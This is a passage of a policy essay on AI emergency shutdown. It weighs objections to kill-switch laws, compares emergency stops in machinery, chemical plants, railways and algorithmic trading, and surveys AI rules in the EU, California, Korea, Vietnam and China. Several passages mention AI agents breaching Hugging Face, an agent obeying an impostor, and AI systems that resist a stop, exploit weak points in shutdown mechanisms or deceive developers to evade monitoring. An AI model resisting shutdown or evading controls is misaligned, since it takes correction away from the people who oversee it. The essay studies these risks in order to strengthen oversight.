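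This is a strong argument against expecting much from a public power in a fast emergency, but a weaker one against a duty on companies, because a company would use its own switch without waiting for the federal government. Some emergencies also last longer than a few hours. If a company refused to withdraw a model that criminals had been misusing for weeks, an order that took two days to prepare could still prevent a lot of harm.

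Thierer also doubts that the July incident was an example of a rogue AI. He says that, by most accounts, the system did what it was directed to do and found security vulnerabilities along the way. The security researcher Gary McGraw calls the test environment "very badly engineered", according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), and blames the people who built it. He thinks regulators should require companies to disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing, but should not dictate what companies can build.

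McGraw may well be right about the engineering, but an emergency stop is meant for cases where the engineering turns out to be bad. It also makes little difference to Hugging Face whether its attacker was rogue or obedient. Disclosure would help outsiders judge the risk in advance, but it would not halt a system that had gone wrong. McGraw also distrusts company insiders as judges of safety, and dismisses even outside evaluators placed within the companies, comparing them to cult members who report on their own cult. That distrust is a reason to put the duty in law and have an outsider check that the switch works.

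### Who could abuse the power?

The most serious objection to a government power to shut down AI systems is that officials will misuse it. Thierer considers misuse "far more likely" than successful use. He worries especially about a shutdown switch for an information technology, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference. Many people now get political information from AI models, and an official who could suspend a model could interrupt that information shortly before an election.

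A 2010 proposal in Congress would have created an "internet kill switch" for the federal government to use in severe cyber or national-security emergencies, according to *Reason*. Its backers abandoned it, partly because critics feared for free speech. AI companies also have a more recent reason for concern. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

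A company might not dare to resist a wrongful shutdown order. According to Reason, violating an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

The best reply is that the government already has this power. LawAI, an institute for AI law, calls the June order an unprecedented use of export controls. After the order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument. If he is right, defeating a kill-switch bill leaves officials free to keep improvising, whereas a statute could at least require them to give reasons and meet a standard.

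That reply works only if the statute replaces the older routes. If Congress adds a carefully limited shutdown power but leaves export and procurement law as they were, an official with bad motives can choose whichever law requires the least justification. So anyone who supports a new power as a protection against abuse should also want limits on the old ones.

Requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems is less open to abuse than giving governments the power to order a shutdown, but it could still be abused. The June order was conspicuous because it cut off everyone, whereas a company with finer controls could cut off one group of users quietly. Those controls would allow a proportionate response to an emergency, but they would also make it easier for a government to silence a particular newspaper or campaign.

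Klaassen and Frazier object that the proposals leave the basic questions about a shutdown switch "dangerously unclear". They point to public alarm about AI. Six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that it will someday destroy humanity, and half want a pause in development. In their title, they ask who, "if anyone", should have a licence to kill AI, which leaves open the possibility that nobody should.

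Perez starts from almost the same gaps but concludes that lawmakers need to study shutdown as a separate subject. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust a legislature to answer the questions well. Perez sees a vague power as a reason to write a better bill, whereas someone with little trust in the legislature would see it as a reason to vote against the bill. Vagueness counts against granting a public power now, but not against giving shutdown its own heading in a voluntary standard, where engineers and lawyers could work out the answers before anybody had the authority to act on them.

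Critics of Frazier have questioned whether waiting would produce better law. In an earlier dispute over New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to write and publish a safety protocol, a reply in Lawfare argued that if such laws fail, the likely result is worse law or no law at all. That dispute was not about kill switches, but the argument applies well to them too. A legislature that has done nothing before a disaster will probably write its shutdown law in the week after one, when few people will want to discuss safeguards against abuse.

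### The switch as a target

Anything that can halt a major AI service is worth attacking. An intruder could trigger the switch to cause an outage, or disable it before doing something worse. Hackers have already attacked the safety controllers of an industrial plant. Fear of creating a single point of failure also helped defeat the proposed internet kill switch in 2010. The strongest version of the claim is the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

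People who favour emergency shutdown controls also worry that they could create new vulnerabilities. In 2024 some researchers proposed chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed their licence. They warned that the idea carried risks, which meant, according to a report carried by Slashdot, that a badly built switch could become a target for cybercriminals. Song and colleagues say that responses to AI incidents must not introduce new vulnerabilities, and that it will be difficult to verify that emergency mechanisms can withstand human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems.

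Most of the danger from attackers exists even without a mandate. If most laboratories already have ways to shut down their systems, as Clark says, attackers already have a target, and no law currently requires anyone to test how well the companies protect it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not give the government direct access to a company's servers, so an attacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not shut down a system directly from there, but could send a forged order. Companies would need a way to check that an order is genuine, and the agent that obeyed a stranger with the right display name shows how such checks can fail.

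Safeguards against false alarms can also slow the response to real emergencies. Requiring two executives to approve a shutdown prevents someone with one hacked password from causing an outage, but it can delay a necessary stop if one executive is on a long flight. Companies could make small, reversible stops easy to trigger and keep the stricter checks for full shutdown.

The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that some experts want policy to standardise stop protocols across companies. Uniformity would bring a different risk, because if every company installed the same mechanism, one flaw could expose them all at once. That is a good reason for the law to specify what a stop must achieve and leave the design to each company, but it is hardly a reason to have no shutdown duty.

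### Open-weight developers

A duty to be able to shut down an AI system is harder to meet for companies that publish their models' weights, since they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. If the law held such a company responsible for every copy, the company could comply only by not publishing the weights. The duty would in effect ban open-weight models, whether or not lawmakers intended that.

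Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued for openness in response to the July breach, not the bill. He said that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and that it will take "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He runs a platform for sharing models, so he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But his company had just had to defend itself, and shutting down an AI model could hurt defenders who rely on it.

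Supporters of separate rules can answer by limiting each company's duty to what it controls. A developer would have to be able to stop its own service, and a cloud company would have to be able to stop the copies on its servers. This removes the hidden ban but leaves nobody responsible for a copy on a private machine. That gap will matter more if open-weight models become capable of the kind of intrusion that OpenAI's agents carried out in July. To close it, lawmakers would have to regulate the release of the weights, because by the time of an emergency there may be nobody to receive a shutdown order.

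## How other industries regulate emergency stops

Machinery, process plants and railways have long had specific rules for emergency stops, as part of a wider safety regime. Financial trading is the closest comparison to AI, because it also relies on fast software that acts without prior human approval. The European Union and the United States made different choices about whether emergency stops in trading need their own rules.

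Perez sorts stops into four kinds according to what makes them difficult. Anyone can halt an escalator at once, usually safely. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause a chemical release. On a railway, halting one train changes what the trains around it may safely do, so staff have to coordinate. With an AI agent, several owners each control part of the activity, and the agent may work against the stop. Real cases can combine these difficulties. The kinds differ in the type of difficulty, and Perez doesn't claim that a railway is harder to stop than a chemical plant.

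### Machinery

Emergency stops on machines have their own international standard, ISO 13850. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override all the machine's other functions. Designers must put the button within reach of the operator and anyone else who might need it.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and distinguishes three ways of stopping:

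- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, since a machine that still has power might move again. The choice depends on the machine. A heavy grinding wheel may keep spinning for minutes after the power is cut, so it is safer to brake it with the motor before cutting the power. For the invoice agent, revoking its bank credentials at once resembles category 0, while letting it finish or cancel the current payment before revoking them resembles category 1. Telling it to pause while it keeps its credentials resembles category 2, which the machinery standard would not accept as an emergency stop.

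Emergency stops remain subject to general safety regulation. European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but the stop must supplement guards and other protections, not replace them. The law exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk.

Even a well-marked button may go unused. In February 2026, according to Perez, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

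### Process plants

A refinery or chemical plant usually has two control systems. The ordinary one runs the process from day to day. The other, called a safety instrumented system, does nothing until a measurement crosses a danger threshold, and then shuts the process down. IEC 61511 is the international standard for such systems. In a typical design, protection against excess pressure in a reactor works like this:

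1. Three sensors measure the pressure.
2. A dedicated computer compares the readings with a limit that engineers set in advance. It acts when two of the three exceed the limit, so one broken sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one.
3. The computer cuts the electric current that holds the feed valve open.
4. A spring closes the valve, and the reactor receives no more material.
5. The valve stays shut until an operator has found the cause and resets the system by hand.

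Because an electric current holds the valve open, a power failure or a cut cable also shuts the process down. Perez notes that this design is common in the industry, although the standard does not require it.

The standard also defines four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A shutdown function at SIL 1 fails, on average, between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. Each higher level reduces the failure rate tenfold, to between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at SIL 4. The stop in the earlier independence calculation, which fails one time in ten, would just miss SIL 1.

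These figures depend heavily on testing. Suppose a valve can jam without anyone noticing, at a rate of λ jams a year, and engineers test it every *T* years. A jam is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. When λ*T* is small, the chance that the valve is already jammed when the plant needs it is therefore about:

λ*T*/2

A valve that jams on average once in fifty years (λ = 0.02) and is tested yearly will be jammed about 1% of the time. Testing the same valve every three months cuts this to 0.25%. By the same reasoning, an AI company that never tests its shutdown can say very little about how reliable that shutdown is.

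Under IEC 61511, the safety system should generally be separate from the ordinary controls, so that whatever breaks the controls does not also break the shutdown. Engineers who want to combine the two must build the ordinary controls to the safety standard as well, which is expensive. This separation is the closest established practice to the independence Perez wants for AI.

People can also order a shutdown. Among many other things, the US federal standard on process safety requires written procedures that specify when operators must carry out an emergency shutdown and which qualified operators are responsible. An ordinary employee who sees the danger first has only the right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure him. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a stronger rule for refineries, which lets any employee recommend a shutdown and requires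 employers to give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. California thus answered two of Perez's questions, on authority and on whose knowledge counts, in a few lines of a general safety rule.

Emergency stop procedures can fail if people misread the warning. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

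The shutdown system itself can also fail. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that decide whether to shut the process down. Perez reports that the plant discovered the malware only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

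The controllers shut down when something went wrong, which probably saved the plant from a worse outcome. But an attacker who made no mistakes could have left the plant running without its last automatic protection, and the operators would have had no reason to suspect it. A separate safety system therefore needs its own security, and an inspector has to check who can change its software as well as whether the valve closes.

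### Railways

On a railway, the person who sees a danger may not be able to judge how a stop will affect the rest of the line. Railway rules therefore divide the job of making an emergency stop among several people and set out what each must do.

Railways have long had to protect a stalled train from the train behind it. In 1898 the rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and, if he received no further signal, treat the silence as a danger signal. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction all carried the charges on duty, so the person who found the danger didn't need permission to stop the next train. Crews can now do this more simply by clipping a wire across the two rails,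 which makes the signalling system register that stretch as occupied and turn the signals behind it to danger.

Passengers have less control. A British law of 1868 gave them a way to alert the crew but not to stop the train. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it sends a message to the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

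This is a sensible design, but passengers may not understand it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little sign of a response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, about 100 people left a train on their own at Clapham Common, and investigators thought that a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed. An AI company that lets customers or outside researchers report a dangerous agent would face the same problem on a smaller scale, because people who report a danger and hear nothing may act on their own.

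Railway regulation has also had to cover what happens after a stop. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes were also holding the train, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. Canadian and American regulators responded with emergency orders on how crews must secure a stopped train. A shutdown can easily create a new danger, as this one did, when the person who switches off one component doesn't know what else depends on it.

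### Financial trading

Trading firms let software send orders to stock exchanges far faster than a person could check them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave an example of the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release adopting its market access rule. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if its owner took two minutes to notice.

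The rule, Rule 15c3-5, therefore relies mainly on blocking bad orders before they reach the exchange. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's own software sends the orders. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers trade under the broker's name with no filter, relying on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls. Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

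The market access rule has no separate article on emergency shutdown. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from the following July.

Just over a year later, on 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital showed that a broker could be subject to the rule and still have no working stop. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

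Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old feature, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 they installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg and that reused its on-switch. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

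From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders that reached the eighth server then set off Power Peg, which no longer had a working mechanism to stop it.

Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

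Senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

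The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

In the argument about AI, this case supports Perez, because Knight's staff could see the problem and were working on it but had no rule that told them when to stop trading. It also supports those who want shutdown to remain part of general safety. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole episode, and the position limits that the rule already required would have cut it short. Knight had broken those explicit requirements, and it might well have neglected an explicit shutdown requirement too.

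The annual certificate did little good. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the losses. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, though he believed when he signed it that the controls did comply. The reviews behind it mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A law requiring AI companies to certify their kill switches could easily do as little good, unless it also required them to test the switches against a realistic failure.

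The SEC (2013) said its case against Knight was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight settled for a $12 million penalty, about a fortieth of what the fault had already cost it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has a separate article on emergency stops in algorithmic trading, Article 12, titled "Kill functionality". The regulation is part of the detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and has applied since January 2018. In an emergency, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

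A firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether "kill functionality" meant a single button for everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows the firm to use several switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, at once. This is close to Perez's view that lawmakers should regulate the act of stopping rather than the device.

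Software suppliers have built the controls the article calls for. CQG's help page *Emergency Controls* describes a screen on which a firm can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, security or algorithm, and limit the cancellation to purchases or sales. The firm must confirm the cancellation before it takes effect. Anthropic could have used similar controls for its users in June 2026.

Article 12 would not have done enough for Knight by itself. It covers only orders that nobody has yet filled, while Knight's losses came from completed trades, and a router that is still running will replace every order the firm cancels. Other articles of the regulation deal with this:

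- An algorithm that has repeated its strategy a preset number of times must switch off automatically, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, and someone who does not answer to the trader must watch as well.
- Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.
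- The firm must have a policy on when to use it, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.
- Every year the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

The automatic switch-off, which would probably have helped Knight most, is among the ordinary checks on orders, in a different article from the kill functionality. The EU gave the kill functionality its own heading but relied on the surrounding rules to make it effective.

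The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to provide a second stop. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it can't cancel them itself, for instance if its own switch has failed. It must also be able to do so when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or the regulator has suspended trading. The regulator's power is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because it takes effect through a market operator that already has the technical means and routine for cancelling orders.

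Despite detailed rules, national regulators diverged in how they supervised algorithmic trading, including the checks on orders, testing and outsourced systems. ESMA published a briefing in February 2026 because of these differences (ESMA 2026). The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

### A separate rule inside a general regime

| Field | Rules on the stop | Who may use it | The wider regime |
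|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | ISO 13850, with stop categories from IEC 60204-1 | Anyone within reach | General machinery safety law |
| Process plants | IEC 61511 for automatic shutdown; an item on emergency shutdown in US federal rules | The safety system automatically; qualified operators | Process-safety and major-accident law |
| Railways | Provisions on alarms, signals and securing trains | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | General railway safety law |
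| Trading in the EU | Article 12 on kill functionality | The firm; the venue in set cases | Rules on algorithmic trading |
| Trading in the US | No separate article | The broker | Rules on market access |

In four of these five rows, the emergency stop has its own standard, article or set of provisions. It doesn't have its own statute or agency in any of them. These industries have mostly adopted two of the four senses of "separate", a separate heading and a duty to be able to stop. Governments can usually order a halt too, as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft, but they use general safety powers.

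These examples are decent evidence that a duty to be able to stop can have its own article while the rest of safety law stays intact. They are weaker evidence that such an article prevents accidents, because none of these sources compares accident rates with and without one. The US trading rule also shows that a regulator can enforce shutdown requirements without a separate article. After Knight's losses, the SEC used a general duty to manage risk to fault the firm for lacking a way to halt its router. But Knight learned exactly what that duty required of its shutdown procedures only after it had lost the money, whereas a separate article lets companies know beforehand.

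### Where the comparison fails for AI

The comparison works fairly well for an AI agent that one company runs on its own servers for a narrow task. The invoice agent is not very different from a trading algorithm, and most of RTS 6 would make sense for it if "payments" replaced "orders". The comparison works much less well for a general-purpose model with thousands of customers, or for an agent that has escaped.

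One difficulty in applying these rules to AI is that copies of a system can run in many places. A factory press is in one place, and a trading firm's orders all arrive at known venues with a label identifying the sender. Article 12 depends on that label. AI agents have no equivalent, which is why Hugging Face could not tell in July whose agents were attacking it. AI also has no counterpart to the trading venue, where a second switch would stop every order from a faulty member. A cloud company could do this only for the copies on its own servers.

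Ownership is another difference between AI and these industries. The US market access rule could give one broker direct and exclusive control because every order has to pass through a broker. When the parts of an AI system belong to different owners, no company is in that position. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would have to work out before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. Railways also divide control, but a rule book sets out what each person must do, and everyone involved already works on the same line. AI companies could write such a rule book among themselves, but they would have to include customers and cloud providers who may not know that an agent is running on their systems.

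AI systems also have no agreed safe state. A press is safe when nothing moves, and a reactor is safe at a pressure and temperature that engineers have worked out in advance. The safe state is less clear in trading, since Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its router had stopped. An AI agent may leave scheduled tasks behind, as the invoice agent would, and Perez thinks a clean stop has to deal with each of them. Because the safe state will depend on the job, a single standard for all AI systems could not define it, but could probably require companies to do so. A safe state was easier to define under the older rules because each developed around one technology in one industry.

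The last difference is that an AI system may act against the stop. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. The SIL figures depend on the absence of deliberate resistance. The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that a valve is equally likely to jam on any day, whether or not the plant needs it then. If an agent can find the weak point in a shutdown mechanism and misbehave only when that point is open, the average failure rate does little to predict how often the stop will fail when it is needed.

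Triton is the closest industrial precedent for an attack on a shutdown system, although the attackers were human. Safes may be a better model than valves for rating an AI shutdown mechanism, because testers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist skilled people with tools. A similar rating for a shutdown mechanism would need testers at least as capable as the agent the mechanism has to stop, and the rating would go out of date whenever a company released a more capable agent.

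## Whether existing AI rules secure the ability to stop

In older industries, the duty to be able to stop comes mostly from a general safety law. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only the EU AI Act legally requires companies to build in a way to stop an AI system, and that duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. California's legislature passed a broader duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Many other AI rules require companies to report accidents or ask them not to release a dangerous model, but these measures do little about a model that is already running.

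### The EU's "stop" button

The AI Act's stop requirement applies to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a program that scores loan applicants would. The Act calls the company that develops and sells such a program the provider, and a bank that uses it the deployer.

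The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people a deployer assigns to oversight must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

Several qualifications weaken this duty. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers must build oversight measures into the system only when technically feasible, and may instead identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could therefore argue that its loan program needs only a simple stop, or that the bank should supply one.

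The article also doesn't define a safe state, set a time limit for the halt, require anyone to test the button or specify what evidence should prompt the overseer to press it. Providers must assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use, but Perez points out that this happens before anyone uses the system. Recital 73, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, adds that a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that it can't override. That is close to the independence a stop needs, but the article doesn't repeat it, and a recital alone creates no duty.

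Article 26(5) gives the deployer a separate duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must monitor the loan program by following the provider's instructions. If the bank has reason to think that the program may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the program and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.

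This is a real duty to stop, but it covers only the bank's own use, so every other bank can keep using the same program. Perez adds that the provider writes the instructions and that the bank has no independent way to find risks the instructions miss. After a serious incident, the bank must tell the provider before it tells the regulator. The provider then has up to fifteen days to report the incident, ten if somebody has died, or two in certain other grave cases. Nobody has to confirm to anyone else that the system has stopped running.

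Perez concludes that the duty to act can also move to a company less able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it usually becomes the provider. The original developer then owes that firm information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help show that the product complies with the Act. National regulators and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw products and models, but they cannot order anyone to press the Article 14 stop button.

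These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, the later of two dates given in an online edition of *Article 26*. Until the relevant date, a provider does not breach Article 14 by selling a high-risk system with no means of stopping it.

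### California's "full shutdown"

California nearly adopted a stricter rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from starting to train a very large model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of it. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them.

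A full shutdown would have ended the training of the model, its operation, and the operation of all its "derivatives" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, certain modified copies, and copies combined with other software, such as an agent built around the model. This wording was more precise than that of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The shutdown duty covered only what the developer controlled, so it would not have amounted to a ban on open-weight models, but it would also have left downloaded copies running.

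The definition also had a gap. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a model (one trained further on extra data) as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out any copy that the developer had fine-tuned for $10 million or less, even one running on the developer's own servers. This may have been a drafting mistake, but a company facing an expensive shutdown would have had a reason to use the gap.

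The bill let the developer decide when to enact a full shutdown, but required its safety protocol to describe those conditions in detail. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, let the state's Attorney General see the whole document and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was complying. It also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

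According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model. Perez finds a shutdown duty for these operators in the final bill as well. The bill defined a cluster as machines capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

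Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

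The shutdown duty failed because it was part of a broad safety bill that the governor disliked for other reasons. Neither objection was to the idea that a developer should be able to shut its model down. Newsom's later order to study a kill switch, reported by The Indian Express, fits this reading. This is a practical argument for putting the duty in its own statute, which critics of a separate category tend to overlook.

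### Rules elsewhere

Several other instruments mention stopping. The details below come from Perez's survey, which covers the texts and not how officials have used them.

| Instrument | What it provides | Is it binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NIST's MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override or deactivate a system | No | The system's behaviour or results don't fit its intended use |
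| South Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Agency heads can request an "emergency shutdown" from a developer, provider or user | The recipient must comply unless it has good cause, but the law only recommends having the switch | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea: Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026) | A minister can order a company to cease a violation | Yes | An investigation has found a breach of the Act |
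| Vietnam: Law on AI (in force March 2026) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system; state agencies can require a suspension | Yes | A serious incident |
| China: generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing and sending illegal content; regulators can suspend a service | Yes | Illegal content; for a suspension, a serious breach or a refusal to correct one |
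| China: human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit functions or stop the service, and keep records | Yes | A major security threat |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies promise not to develop or deploy certain models | No | Safeguards can't keep the risk below a set threshold |

Under South Korea's older law, an official can demand an emergency shutdown from a company that never had to prepare for one, the same weakness the US government ran into in June 2026. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the heads of all the central agencies and no one body is responsible for using it.

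He regards Vietnam's law as the most complete national allocation of responsibility because it gives both the company and the state a role after a serious incident. But the general rule applies only after an incident, so nobody has a duty to suspend a system that is about to cause harm. A temporary provision does let the state halt older systems that pose a risk of serious harm. The Chinese rules aim mainly at controlling information, and they provide for stopping content or a service without requiring anyone to be able to halt the underlying model.

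### Reporting duties and company promises

Two American states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Perez, both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Developers have fifteen days to report an incident in California and seventy-two hours in New York. When people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to inform an authority within twenty-four hours.

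Neither law requires the developer to halt the model, gives the office that receives the report the power to have it halted, or specifies what that office should do next. A state official who learned that a model was actively evading its developer's controls might be able to do no more than file the report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must consider, among other risks, people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they determine that its systemic risks are not acceptable. Withdrawing a model would usually mean no longer running it for customers, so this is a commitment of sorts to halt a running model, though the company itself decides when the risk is unacceptable.

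Perez found no commitment to halt a running model in the main safety frameworks of the three frontier developers he examined.

- Anthropic's framework, in its version of July 2026, commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios, which depend on what its competitors are doing.
- Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release when the remaining risk is too high.
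- OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Microsoft's general Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, is more detailed and requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every copy. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, one option is to discontinue it. But the standard doesn't require developers to build a shutdown capability.

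Companies have stopped AI activities without any such promise. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June. In August it disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, neither of which it had announced at the time. OpenAI's August rule on pausing activities after uncleared security alerts also goes beyond its published framework. So these developers can stop at least some of what they run, but they lack a public commitment that outsiders could hold them to. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act complain about this lack. Perez did not examine the frameworks of other frontier developers, such as Meta and xAI.

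### Seven out of forty

Perez counts an instrument as containing a binding stop requirement if it gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the capacity to halt. Seven of his forty instruments qualify: the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, the two Chinese measures in the table, and California's AI Transparency Act.

The only binding American stop in the survey comes from the Californian law, which deals with markers showing that content came from an AI system. If a customer who licenses a system alters it so that it can no longer include these markers, the company that supplied it must revoke the licence within ninety-six hours of finding out. Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. These require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator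 to end the conversation.

Of the seven instruments Perez examines, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws target a system in operation. The other four target a service or a particular use. Perez finds none of the seven complete. None provides for stopping several parts of an agent's system at once, or specifies what state those parts should be left in, who may restart the system, or what evidence they would need. In most of them, either the company judges for itself whether the conditions for a stop exist, or an official can act only after finding a breach.

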